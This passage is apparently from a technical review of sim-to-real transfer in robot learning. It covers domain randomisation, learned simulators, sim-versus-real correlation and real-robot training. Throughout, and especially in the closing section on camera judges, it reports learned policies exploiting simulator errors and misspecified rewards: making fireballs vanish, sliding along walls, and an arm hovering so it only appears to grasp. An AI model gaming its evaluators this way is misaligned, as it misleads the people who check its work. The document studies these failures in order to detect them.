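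In a further test, Akkaya and colleagues erased the policy's memory partway through simulated trials. The next flip of the cube took longer, although neither the hand nor the cube had changed, and later flips sped up again. When they changed the physics and left the memory intact, the policy also became more likely to fail, probably because it was still acting on what it had inferred about the old physics.

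In the two-gait example, a policy that uses memory to recognise the glitchy friction setting can use gait A there and gait B everywhere else. Ignoring the time it takes to identify the setting, this policy averages (10 + 4 × 6) / 5 = 6.8, compared with 6 for gait B alone. Randomisation then limits when the policy uses the exploit but doesn't remove it. The real robot is safe from the exploit as long as its floor never resembles the glitchy setting.

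### A guarantee and its assumptions

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, proved limits on how badly a randomised policy can do in reality. Their measure differs from the performance gap, because it compares the policy with the best one possible for the real robot:

shortfall = best possible real return − the policy's real return

In the simplest version, one of M simulators matches reality exactly, but nobody knows which. Training has found the policy with the highest average return over all M, and this policy can use memory.

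Suppose that some other policy has a shortfall of at most C in every simulator. It might begin by testing the floor, for instance, and then walk accordingly. The randomised policy's average return is at least as high, so its average shortfall is also at most C, and its M shortfalls add up to at most M × C. None of them can be negative. Even if the whole total falls on the simulator that matches reality, therefore:

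real shortfall ≤ M × C

Chen and colleagues then construct a policy whose C grows only as about the square root of the episode's length. If an episode is four times as long, the bound on the loss per step roughly halves, because the policy has more time to benefit from what it has inferred. They point out that a policy without memory can't achieve this in the worst case.

With continuous ranges, the chance of drawing reality exactly is zero, so the bound uses draws that come close:

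real shortfall ≤ C / q + L × ε

Here q is the chance that a draw lands within a distance ε of reality, and L measures how quickly the policy's return changes with that distance. Wider ranges can make q very small. Doubling the width of ten independent, uniform ranges divides q by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and multiplies the first term by about the same factor. OpenAI's hand nevertheless did better as its ranges widened, which is consistent with the theorem because it bounds only the worst case.

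The most important assumption is that one of the simulators matches reality. If none matches exactly, the simulation lemma can still bound the extra loss, but only if a single simulator is close to reality in every situation. A glitch shared by all the simulators violates this condition.

The theorem also assumes that the robot can get from any state to any other in a limited average time. A hand that has dropped its block can't do this, and neither can a robot that can't get up after a fall. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption the shortfall can grow in proportion to the length of the episode, which makes the guarantee useless.

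Companies use the method without such guarantees. In *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Figure describes how it trained a walking controller for its Figure 02 humanoid. Thousands of simulated robots, each with different physical parameters, practised on varied terrain and dealt with trips, slips and shoves. Figure says that ten real robots then walked using the same network without adjustments. The real robots also correct their joint torques about a thousand times a second to compensate for errors in the motor model, so randomisation was not solely responsible. The company gives no fall rates and no comparison with a policy trained without randomisation.

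### Choosing the ranges

Ranges that are too narrow may not include the real robot, while ranges that are too wide make a single policy handle conditions that call for different behaviour. A walk that must work on both ice and rubber will probably use short, careful steps, which are needlessly slow on rubber. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe both problems in *Beyond Domain Randomization*. They say that policies trained with fixed ranges can become overly cautious, or fail badly when the robot changes a lot, for example when it carries a heavy load. Very wide ranges can also stop a policy from learning at all. When Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies with fixed ranges, the policies took longer to learn from wider ranges, and the team suspects that a hard enough task would become impossible to learn.

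Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, compared several sets of ranges on the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot that had to walk along a five-metre track at 2 metres per second. They first trained a policy without randomisation, then changed one simulator parameter at a time to find the values at which it could still walk. They gave these limits to GPT-4, a language model, and asked it to choose which parameters to vary and by how much. GPT-4 produced 16 sets of ranges, and the team trained policies with each. The policies in this table all had the same reward:

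| Ranges used in training | Average real speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| No randomisation | 1.21 |
| Ranges designed by human experts | 1.35 |
| The full limits | 1.43 |
| Random choices within the limits | 0.98 |
| GPT-4's choices within the limits | 1.66 |
| GPT-4's choices without the limits | 0.09 |

Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between trials, but the result in the last row is clear. Without the limits, 15 of the 16 sets led to jerky, dangerous movement that often triggered the robot's motor protection, and the team scored those as zero. GPT-4 was therefore useful mainly for narrowing ranges that simulation had already shown to be feasible. Its best set reached 1.83 metres per second, but the team identified that set by testing all 16 on the robot, so the average of 1.66 is a fairer figure. Randomisation mattered much less here than for OpenAI's hand, since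 the robot could walk reasonably well without it.

Ma and colleagues also trained the Go1 to balance on a yoga ball, which their simulator could not model accurately because the ball is soft and bouncy. The real robot, loosely strapped to a person for safety, stayed on for 15 seconds on average, compared with 11 in the randomised simulation. A policy can sometimes transfer even when reality lies outside the range of simulations it was trained on, although there is no theoretical guarantee that it will.

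Engineers can also let the real robot decide. Muratore and colleagues proposed in 2020 to choose the ranges φ by real returns alone:

choose φ to maximise J_real(θ*(φ))

Here θ*(φ) is the policy trained with the ranges φ. The program picks a few values of φ at random, trains a policy with each, and runs the policies on the robot. It then fits a statistical model that predicts the real return for untried ranges, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. It uses the model to choose which ranges to try next, and repeats the cycle until the robot does well enough or the budget runs out.

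They tested this on a pendulum that a motor had to swing upright and on a robot arm that had to catch a ball in a cup. Policies trained without randomisation solved both tasks in simulation but failed on the real machines. Fixed ranges often worked, but the tuned ranges gave a higher median return and less variation between policies. But the fixed ranges were chosen at random, so an expert might have picked better ones.

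Real returns provide evidence from outside the simulator, so this kind of tuning can steer away from ranges that lead to an exploit. But it can't tell an exploit from a failed training run, and it can't help if every choice of ranges leads to the same exploit. It is also slow. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, the same method took 20 hours and produced policies that walked at 1.28 metres per second, while GPT-4's ranges took 3 hours.

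Randomising a simulator's parameters, whatever the ranges, cannot make up for something important that the simulator leaves out. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), the team trained a four-legged robot while varying friction, mass and other quantities by 5% to 20%, but transfer remained difficult until they added a motor model learned from recordings.

Despite the automated methods, *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* concludes that the choice of ranges remains "largely empirical". For example, *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains humanoids to move like people, added rough ground to its simulation because the ankles were too stiff when the policy first ran on a real Unitree G1. It introduced the rough ground only halfway through training so that the robot could first learn the style of the movements on a flat floor.

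## Exploits of simulators that are themselves neural networks

Engineers can train a neural network to predict the robot's next state and use this network, called a learned simulator, in place of a physics engine, rather than correcting or randomising the engine.

The network learns from recorded examples, each containing the robot's recent states, the command it received and the state that followed. To simulate a run, a program gives the network a recorded starting state and the policy's command, treats the network's prediction as the new state, gets the policy's next command, and repeats. Researchers call these runs imagined because they use neither a robot nor a physics engine.

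Every prediction is slightly wrong, and the next one starts from that wrong state. Suppose each prediction adds an error of ε, and the network multiplies any existing error by a factor a. After n steps:

error = ε × (1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹)

If a is 1, the error after 100 steps is 100ε. If a is 1.05, it exceeds 2,600ε, and if a is 0.95, it stays below 20ε.

A neural simulator's training affects whether its errors grow or shrink. Joyjeet Singh, an independent researcher, measured this in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*. Networks trained to predict only one step ahead more than tripled a small error over two simulated seconds. Networks trained to predict eight steps in a row from their own output shrank it by more than half. Compared with the eight-step networks, the one-step networks had 14% less error on a single prediction but 2.6 times as much after 100 steps.

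### Cheating an imagined game

An early and well-known exploit of a learned simulator comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a scene from the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs thrown by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute). Ha and Schmidhuber recorded random play and trained a network to predict what would appear next and whether the player would die. They then used an evolutionary search to train a small policy entirely inside the network's version of the game.

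In early experiments, the policy learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from shooting at all during some runs. If a fireball started to form, the policy could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the policy could read the network's internal memory, which made such exploits easier to find.

Their remedy was to make the imagined game more random. The network gives probabilities for several possible futures, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the program chooses among them. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the paper, gives the average scores:

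| Temperature | Score in the imagined game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, so the policies trained at the two lowest temperatures had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the imagined monsters never fired whatever the policy did, so a near-perfect score required no skill. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made exploits less reliable, but too much made the game too hard to learn. The imagined scores were no help in choosing the temperature because they were highest where the real scores were lowest.

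### Short runs and several networks

Another defence is to stop each imagined run before the errors build up. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) started each run from a state recorded in the real environment (for them, a MuJoCo task) and let it continue for only a few steps. They also trained an ensemble, several networks that learn the same task separately, and picked one at random for each prediction so that the policy couldn't depend on one network's mistake.

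On a task with a hopping robot, single-step runs gave much of the benefit. Runs of 200 steps worked less well, and runs of 500 were too inaccurate for effective learning. Across the tasks, the networks tended to underestimate the policy's return, whereas an exploit would make them overestimate it. But the program kept running the latest policy in the real environment and retraining the networks on the results, so it had a chance to correct any errors the policy found.

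The method did much worse when Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, tried it on 15 similar tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which also runs on MuJoCo. On six of them it never improved on a random policy, although the same learner did improve without the imagined data. On the hopping tasks, the typical error of a single prediction was larger than the quantity the network was predicting, so shortening the runs can't fix the problem.

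### A penalty for uncertainty

Sometimes engineers have only a fixed set of recordings and can't collect more. A common defence in this case is to subtract a penalty wherever the network's predictions seem unreliable:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

Here r is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, u is an estimate of the network's error there, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

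Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) proved in *MOPO* when this is safe. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R, and u is at least as large as the network's true error in total variation. A wrong prediction can then make the future look better by at most u × R / (1 − γ). Setting λ = γR / (1 − γ) deducts the discounted value of that maximum at every step, so the penalised return in the network can't exceed the policy's real return. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, λ is 99, so an error of 1% deducts at least 0.99 from a step's reward, which is almost the highest possible reward for a step.

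In practice, nobody knows the true error. MOPO estimates it from the spread that each network in an ensemble predicts for its own output, and the team acknowledges that this estimate comes with no guarantee. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods of this type typically use the disagreement between the networks. A rough estimate can still help a lot. In one test, a simulated ant had to run at an angle after the networks were trained on recordings of it running straight ahead. Its average return was 2,531 with MOPO's penalty and 14 with the method of Janner and colleagues, which has no penalty.

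The penalty fails when the networks all make the same mistake, because they then agree. This can easily happen if their training recordings all lack the same situations. The penalty can also fail if λ is too low or too high. In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) used an ensemble of five networks to train policies for ANYmal D, a later version of the four-legged ANYmal. With λ at 0.5 or less, policies earned high imagined rewards but often collided with things or could not walk when tested outside the network. With λ at 2 or more, they were too cautious. A value in between worked, and the team successfully ran a policy trained this way on the physical robot.

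Methods that rely on the penalty can fail even when the simulator is perfect. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned simulator with the true physics of the test environment, which reduced the penalty to zero. The methods then failed on most tasks.

They traced this to the short runs. When a run stops, the learner estimates how much reward would have followed. Some states are reachable only on the last step of a run, so the learner never acts from them and never corrects its estimates. Training then favours the states it has overrated. The estimated returns grew exponentially, although the rewards stayed normal. The penalty had been hiding this problem, so an inflated return estimate doesn't always mean that the simulated physics is wrong.

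### Recordings without a single fall

Singh audited the simulator behind Li and colleagues' work on a laptop from 2017. The public release contained a trained simulator, a walking policy and 200 seconds of trotting recorded in simulation. Singh rebuilt the simulator's network, checked that it matched the released code exactly, and trained new copies on the recordings. Singh also built a separate model of the robot in MuJoCo to test policies. The released walking policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in this model, so the model was at least good enough for walking.

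The rebuilt simulators accurately predicted recordings held back from training, but policies trained in three of them fell in all 80 MuJoCo episodes. Inside the simulators, the same policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes and earned imagined returns of 3.8 to 5.1. A policy trained in the released simulator earned an imagined return of only 2.1 but fell in just 10% of MuJoCo episodes. The returns aren't strictly comparable, because the rebuilt simulators had no penalty for disagreement.

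Singh found that none of the 10,000 recorded time steps showed a fall, so the networks had no examples of falling to learn from. Even when given the true motion leading up to a fall, the rebuilt simulators predicted it in at most 12% of cases. The failing policies' imagined states and commands were also about seven times as far from the training data as those of the released walking policy. Singh reasonably calls this exploitation, since training had found behaviour that the simulator wrongly predicted to be safe.

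Singh rebuilt the simulator with an ensemble of five predictors and trained two policies with the penalty, but this did not solve the problem. One policy stood still, and the other fell in every MuJoCo episode.

The released ensemble's disagreement was good at ranking which predictions were worse, but it was far too small as an estimate of the error. To cover the usual 68% of outcomes, Singh would have had to multiply it by 6.6 after one step and by 31 after 100. Because this factor grows during the run, a single λ can't correct for it. The disagreement is small partly because the five predictors share most of one network, which limits how much their predictions can differ.

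Singh then generated 6 million time steps in MuJoCo, including noisy and random movement, and trained new simulators from scratch. In one of them, the policy learned to end each imagined episode after a single step, because the penalty for disagreement outweighed any reward it could get by walking. Singh attributes part of this failure to design mistakes, including too little training, so the failure is weak evidence about what more data can achieve.

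### Better predictions, worse policies

In the last experiment, Singh started from the released simulator, which produced walking policies, and trained 18 copies of it slightly further on MuJoCo data. All 18 predicted the robot's motion in MuJoCo better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed to walk. Twenty small training updates at the original learning rate were enough to cause this. If Singh had picked the three copies with the lowest one-step error, all three would have failed.

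These 13 failures may not have been exploits. Only 2 of the 18 copies were more accurate than the original when predicting 100 steps ahead, so long-range errors may explain some of the failures. The predictors in most of the copies also disagreed more, so the penalty for walking may have been too high. Singh did not determine the cause.

A more useful check was to run the released walking policy inside each simulator and measure how well it followed its commands. The resulting ranking of simulators had a correlation of about 0.8 with how well their own policies later walked. But the check requires a policy that already works, and it may only measure how far each copy had drifted from the original.

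The audit covers one robot and one gait on flat ground. All the data came from simulation, and no policy ran on hardware. The policies had little training, and even the best ones from the released simulator and its lightly compressed copies fell in 31% to 45% of episodes in the main tests. All 18 copies were made from the same network. The main planned comparisons between different checks were inconclusive.

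Other work, though, supports the view that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee good control. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) altered only the last layer of a network that a controller used to balance a pole on a cart, and kept the network's predictions on test data at least as accurate as before. The controller's reward still fell from 176 to 98, because a small error at the wrong moment was enough to change its actions.

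Accuracy on recorded data is therefore not evidence that a simulator is safe to optimise against, as Ross and Bagnell's bound already suggested. Low error still matters, because a policy is unlikely to learn to walk in a simulator that can't predict ordinary walking.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a related argument mathematically. It calls a simulator exploitable if there are two policies for which one scores higher in the simulator and the other scores higher in reality. If policies can vary continuously, this is almost unavoidable unless the simulator ranks every policy correctly. But the definition counts even misordering two gaits whose speeds differ by a millimetre per second, and it counts errors that training never finds. Under a looser definition that tolerates small errors, the paper derives a limit on how far ahead a simulator can safely be used to plan.

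### Video simulators that predict success

Some newer learned simulators generate video of what a robot's cameras would see after each command. Engineers use them to evaluate policies without running a robot, and increasingly to train policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements.

*DreamTrue* (2026) tests how well this kind of grading works. Human judges watched videos generated by Ctrl-World, a published video simulator, and decided whether each attempt at a two-armed task had succeeded. In 26 cases, the video showed a success but the attempt had failed in the reference physics simulation, so only 76% of the predicted successes were real. Ctrl-World overestimated the success rate by just 5.4 percentage points because it also showed some real successes as failures. An average can look fairly accurate while many individual results are wrong, and a learner could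 learn to exploit the false successes.

*WoVR* (2026) and *HaWMPO* (2026) train policies on generated video and aim to stop them from exploiting errors in it. *WoVR* warns that these errors create false signs of success, which reinforcement learning encourages policies to exploit. It restricts how training uses the generated runs, and reports higher success rates both in simulation and on real robots. *HaWMPO* penalises the parts of a run where the video looks least reliable. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) instead changes the simulator so that it generates failures as well as successes.

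In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how badly existing networks handle failure. They tested Cosmos Policy, which predicts future images and a score for success, on simulated manipulation tasks. It gave a passing score to 79% of 484 failed attempts but to only about 70% of successful ones. Its scores distinguished failures from successes no better than chance.

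To repair the network, the researchers took successful demonstrations and changed the commands partway through, for example by making the gripper let go too early. They ran each altered version to see whether it failed, then trained the network on the results. The share of failures that the network passed fell to 30%, but the share of successes it rejected rose from 31% to 38%. On another set of tasks, the repaired network passed only 2.5% of failures but also rejected 99% of successes. A low rate of false successes is therefore not enough to show that a simulator can recognise failure.

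The kind of failure in the training data also mattered. With equal amounts of data, altered demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124 between the average scores for success and failure, while failures collected by running a policy produced a gap of only 0.014. Adding some falls to Singh's recordings might therefore not have been enough. The network may also need examples in which different commands from the same starting point lead to different outcomes.

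## Testing and training on real robots

A policy's score in a simulator, whether a physics engine or a neural network, is a prediction of how it will perform on a real robot. Engineers can check the prediction by running the same policies in the simulator and on the robot. They can also train on the robot itself, which rules out simulator exploits, but each mistake then takes time and sometimes costs money.

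### Nine policies in a scanned room

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) tested how well Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces, predicts the performance of robots that navigate by camera. Habitat had hosted a 2019 competition for navigation policies, and the team wanted to know whether such results would hold on a robot. At each step, the policy receives a camera image and the distance and direction of a goal. It then turns 30 degrees, moves forward 25 centimetres or stops. It succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal.

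The team arranged cardboard obstacles in a lab room in three layouts, scanned each layout with a 3D camera, and loaded the scans into the simulator Habitat. They had trained nine policies by reinforcement learning on scans of other buildings. Each policy made each of five trips three times in each layout, in the simulated room and on the LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, for a total of 405 runs in each setting. At about six minutes a trip, the real runs took 40.5 hours, and safety rules required a person to watch them. The simulated runs took less than a minute.

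With settings close to the competition's, all but one of the policies succeeded on nearly every simulated trip, but their real success rates varied widely. Kadian and colleagues traced much of the problem to collisions. In Habitat, a robot that hits a wall slides along it, while the real robot's bump sensors make it stop. Many simulators and game engines allow sliding because it makes a character easier for a person to steer. Policies trained with sliding had learned to use it to cut corners. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line between its endpoints, even where that line passed through a wall, so some routes appeared shorter than the shortest possible one.

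The researchers then switched off sliding in the test simulator and reran the nine policies without retraining them. The simulated scores now followed the real ones much more closely.

### What the correlation measures

To quantify the agreement, Kadian and colleagues calculated the sim-vs-real correlation, which is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the policies' simulated and real scores. If policy i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all policies, then:

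correlation = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √( Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² )

A policy increases the numerator of the correlation coefficient if it scores above average both in simulation and on the real robot, or below average in both. The coefficient is 1 if the scores lie on a rising straight line and close to 0 if they have no linear relationship.

The correlation between success rates in simulation and on real robots was 0.18 with sliding and 0.844 without it. The correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875 for a score that also accounts for route length. The simulator at first put 9 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order by that score, and later 5.

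The higher figures are probably somewhat inflated, because the team chose the simulator settings using the same real runs it then reported agreement with. It tried sliding on and off with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements, and kept the combination that agreed best. This selection can't explain most of the improvement, because the settings that gave 0.18 and 0.844 both had no movement error and differed only in sliding. The sample is also small. By the standard approximation, a correlation of 0.844 from nine policies has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.41 to 0.97.

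Simulated scores can correlate highly with real ones and still be inaccurate. If every policy's success rate were 30 percentage points lower on the robot than in simulation, the correlation would be 1. The simulator would rank the policies correctly, but its scores alone couldn't establish whether the best one was reliable enough to use.

### Did sliding harm the policies?

Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world", but their own results are less clear. The table shows average scores on the real robot. A failed trip scores 0, and a successful one scores up to 1, depending on how direct the route was. "Noise" means random error in the simulated robot's movements during training.

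| Camera input | No sliding, half noise | No sliding, full noise | Sliding, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Depth estimated from colour | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Colour only | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

The policies trained with sliding never came last, and among those that used only colour images, the one trained with sliding did best by a wide margin. But the policies trained with sliding were also the only ones trained without noise, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Sliding may have hurt performance and training without noise may have made up for it, especially since the team suspected that its noise model was unrealistic.

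A further test in simulated homes full of furniture provides better evidence of harm. When the team switched off sliding, the average score of policies trained with it dropped from 0.61 to 0.34, while that of policies trained without it dropped from 0.63 to 0.46. The policies trained with sliding evidently depended on it more, and the lab room may have had too few obstacles for this to matter much. The policies trained without sliding could not have learned the exploit, but they also lost points because sliding had reduced the effect of their collisions.

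The exploit clearly spoiled Habitat as a way of comparing policies. Whether it made the policies worse at driving a real robot remains uncertain.

### Ranking general-purpose robot policies

Much of the recent work on the correlation between simulated and real performance concerns vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models can attempt so many tasks that testing them thoroughly on real robots is impractical.

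Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces*, built a collection of more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes and used it to test several such models. They compared the models' simulated success rates for picking up objects with results from 752 real picking tasks in RoboArena, a project that pools robot tests from many laboratories. The Pearson correlation was 0.96, and the Spearman correlation, which uses only the models' rank order, was 0.98. There were fewer real trials of opening and closing things such as drawers, and the correlations for those tasks were positive but less certain.

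These numbers are much higher than Habitat's original 0.18, but the policies in the two tests had different opportunities to learn exploits. All nine of Kadian and colleagues' policies had learned in Habitat, and the three trained with sliding switched on each had 500 million steps in which to discover it. The main models in *MolmoSpaces* had learned mostly from recordings of real robots and had no training on the benchmark, so they had no opportunity to adapt to its errors. The high correlation is good evidence that the simulator can rank policies trained elsewhere, but much weaker evidence that it could rank policies trained in it by reinforcement learning.

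Other simulators have produced similar correlations. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.91 across three tasks. *RoboWorld* (2026), which uses a learned simulator that generates video, reports a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 for eight policies.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports less favorable results for simulators. It tested five vision-language-action models on nine tabletop tasks, with 1,115 attempts on a real arm and 11,800 in three existing simulators. The tests varied the lighting and image quality, the layout, the wording of the instructions and the objects. The average Spearman correlation between simulated and real results was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM.

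Results vary widely around these averages. VLA-Arena ranked the five models in the same order as the real-robot tests when the wording changed, but its ranking had zero correlation with the real one when the images changed. With only five models, swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers the Spearman correlation from 1 to 0.9, so small differences in correlation between simulators mean little.

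The team also found that the models failed for similar reasons in the best simulator and on the real arm. On the real arm, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by changes of layout. REALM reproduced this pattern, but in VLA-Arena, layout changes hurt most. When the team briefly trained the models on data from REALM, the average correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.875. They warn that too much of this training makes a model repeat fixed movements, which hides how well it handles anything new.

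Rank correlation treats all swaps of neighbouring policies alike, even though some matter far more than others. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 78% and 40% of real attempts. A simulator that swaps the first two has made a trivial mistake, and one that swaps the last two has made a serious one, but the Spearman correlation is 0.5 in both cases. Researchers therefore also report the mean maximum rank violation, which *SimFoundry* (2026) explains as follows:

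1. For each policy, find all the others that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it.
2. Among these, take the largest difference in real performance (or zero if there are none).
3. Average the results over all policies.

In the example, the trivial swap gives (2 + 2 + 0) / 3, or about 1.3 percentage points, and the serious one gives (0 + 38 + 38) / 3, or about 25. In the comparison of the three simulators, the average was about 13 points for SIMPLER, 6 for VLA-Arena and 3 for REALM.

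None of these measures shows whether two policies with the same score behave alike. *R2S-Eval* (2026) argues that overall correlations leave out differences in behaviour and don't show how stable a ranking is. In *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025) propose also measuring how far the simulated and real movements diverge. That should help expose exploits, since a robot that succeeds in simulation by sliding along a wall will follow a different path in reality, even if it also reaches the goal.

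### Where transfer stands in late 2026

According to *Physical AI*, walking policies trained entirely in simulation, with domain randomisation and learned motor models, now regularly work on real legged robots without further training.

Object handling is harder to transfer from simulation than walking. Contact, soft materials and camera images all differ between simulation and reality, and *Physical AI* notes that successful transfer usually involves some real data. A walking robot can probably also tolerate more error, because it can correct a slightly misplaced foot with the next step, while a gripper that closes a few millimetres too high may miss the object.

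Small physical errors can make a policy trained in simulation fail on a real robot. In *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation*, Hughes (2026) trained a policy to pick up objects in a rigid-body simulator, using domain randomisation among other techniques, and then ran it on a real arm. When the table was 6 millimetres higher than expected, the policy lifted the object in 36.7% of attempts with a rigid gripper and triggered a safety stop in 53.3%. With a flexible gripper, the same policy lifted the object in 63.3% of attempts and triggered a safety stop in 16.7%.

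The flexible gripper was not used in training. It worked better because it gave way on contact, so a small error in position produced less force. Unlike calibrating the simulator, this approach changes the robot so that the simulator's errors matter less. More than a third of the attempts still failed to lift the object.

Simulated data can be very useful for manipulation even when it isn't enough alone. *Physical AI* describes a study in which adding simulated data to real data improved real performance by an average of 38%. In another study, on pushing objects, simulated data raised success two- to sevenfold when real data was scarce, but the benefit levelled off unless the team also collected more real data. The monograph also describes a vision-language-action model pretrained on 630,000 recordings, all of them simulated, that matched a model pretrained mainly on real ones. It says such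 results are strongest for tasks that depend mainly on geometry, such as picking up and placing objects.

Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, ran an existing search policy on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. It had to search a floor of a university building for objects such as a fridge or a laptop, and it succeeded in 30 of 66 trials (45.5%). The published success rate in simulation was 53.9%, but that was for different rooms and objects, and a difference of this size could easily be due to chance in 66 trials.

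The individual failures are more informative than the gap. The robot twice tried to walk through a glass wall that its sensors had not detected, and the operator had to stop it. In 15 trials it mistook something else for its target. The team had also removed one part of the vision software because it ran too slowly, and lowered the confidence required for a detection because the moving camera blurred its images. These problems came from ordinary mismatch between simulation and reality, not from exploits, and better contact physics would not have fixed them.

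### Learning on the robot itself

A robot that learns in the real world can't be trained on incorrect physics, but it has to learn from far less experience. OpenAI's simulated hand needed about 100 years of practice to learn to turn a block under randomised conditions, and a real hand would wear out before completing that much.

Recent methods need much less training because they start with human help and attempt narrower tasks. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained real robot arms on six tasks, such as inserting a USB plug, hanging a spoon on a hook and opening a drawer. Training took 8 to 45 minutes per task. Each finished policy succeeded in all 50 of its test attempts without assistance.

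A person first demonstrates the task once. During training, a program compares the arm's position with the demonstration and intervenes in two situations:

- If the arm strays more than 2 centimetres from the relevant part of the demonstrated path, the program moves it back towards the path, unless that would mean going backwards.
- If the arm gets stuck near the object, the program moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.

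Once the arm completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the program stops intervening. This matters because the demonstration may be clumsy. In one case it took 99 steps, while the learned policy took 54. When the team never switched off the interventions on the drawer task, performance peaked and then declined, partly because the policy had come to rely on them.

After the same training time, an older method that was given 20 demonstrations but no interventions never succeeded on four of the six tasks, and succeeded in at most 20 of 50 attempts on the other two. A third method, in which a person watches and takes over when necessary, also succeeded in all 50 attempts, but took longer on three of the tasks.

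These results are impressive, but the tasks were very restricted. The arm was already holding the object, the target stayed in the same place, and a person labelled the successes. The training settings let the arm move at most 4 centimetres to either side and turn by little more than a degree. These limits protect the hardware but also leave the learner much less to explore. In one experiment, the team varied the plug's starting position by up to 3 centimetres, and the method still worked well.

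Most training on real robots still needs a person nearby. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), a trained operator supervised every run and took over when the robot was about to fail. The share of steps under human control fell from 15–20% early in training to 0–3% near the end. *UniIntervene* (2026) automates many of the interventions and reports 57% fewer human interventions than the human-supervised method, with a slightly higher success rate.

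Practice takes time and human help even when a robot can reset its own task. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) tested a home-built arm with two policies, one to put a cube in a tray and one to take it out. The policies didn't learn during the test, so it measured only the time and help that practice required. Over 51 minutes, failed attempts took up 27% of the running time under one scheduling rule and 36% under another. The robot also had to call for a person, for example when it had knocked the cube out of reach. *Physical AI* describes a larger study in which robots collected their own data, and resetting objects, detecting success and keeping conditions stable were major burdens. On some tasks, a few human demonstrations helped more than many autonomous attempts.

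Some mistakes are too dangerous for a robot to learn from in the real world. A simulated humanoid can fall thousands of times, but recording energetic movements for *ASAP* was enough to break two real ones. *Physical AI* recommends that a new policy first pass offline checks, then run in a confined space, slowly and without a load, before it operates normally. For risky tasks, real-world learning is therefore more practical as a final stage after simulation than as a replacement for it.

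### When a camera judges success

Training on a real robot doesn't guarantee a correct reward. A person or a program often judges from camera images whether each attempt succeeded, so a learner can score well by producing the right image without completing the task.

Krakovna and colleagues mention a well-known case from 2017, in which people trained a robot arm to grasp an object by judging video clips of its attempts. The arm learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The arm was simulated, but the trick exploited a misspecified reward rather than an error in the physics, so a real arm could fool people watching through a real camera in the same way.

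Automatic judges make similar mistakes even when no learner is exploiting them. Telrandhe and Sharma had to correct their camera system three times. The camera's angle could make a cube in the tray appear to be outside it, a cube that the arm was carrying past could appear to be in the tray, and the arm sometimes hid the tray at the moment of release. They solved the second problem by requiring the cube to stay still for 15 frames. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) points out that if such errors go unnoticed, the false successes enter the training data as good examples and the next policy learns to imitate them.

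Neural networks that grade robot videos have the same weakness. *Robometer* (2026) reports that one of them, RoboReward, often gave full marks in cluttered scenes when the robot was handling the wrong object. A policy trained on those marks often dropped corn into a dish rack instead of the pot.

*CriticHack* (2026) measured how training affects such errors. It used a simulated drawer-opening task, so the researchers knew the true outcome of each attempt. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and acted on the wrong object in 14.1%. Training on scores from either RoboReward or Robometer, another grading network, increased both rates. Training on the true outcome increased success at least as much and left the wrong-object rate unchanged. The task and training method were the same in each case, so the difference came from the reward.

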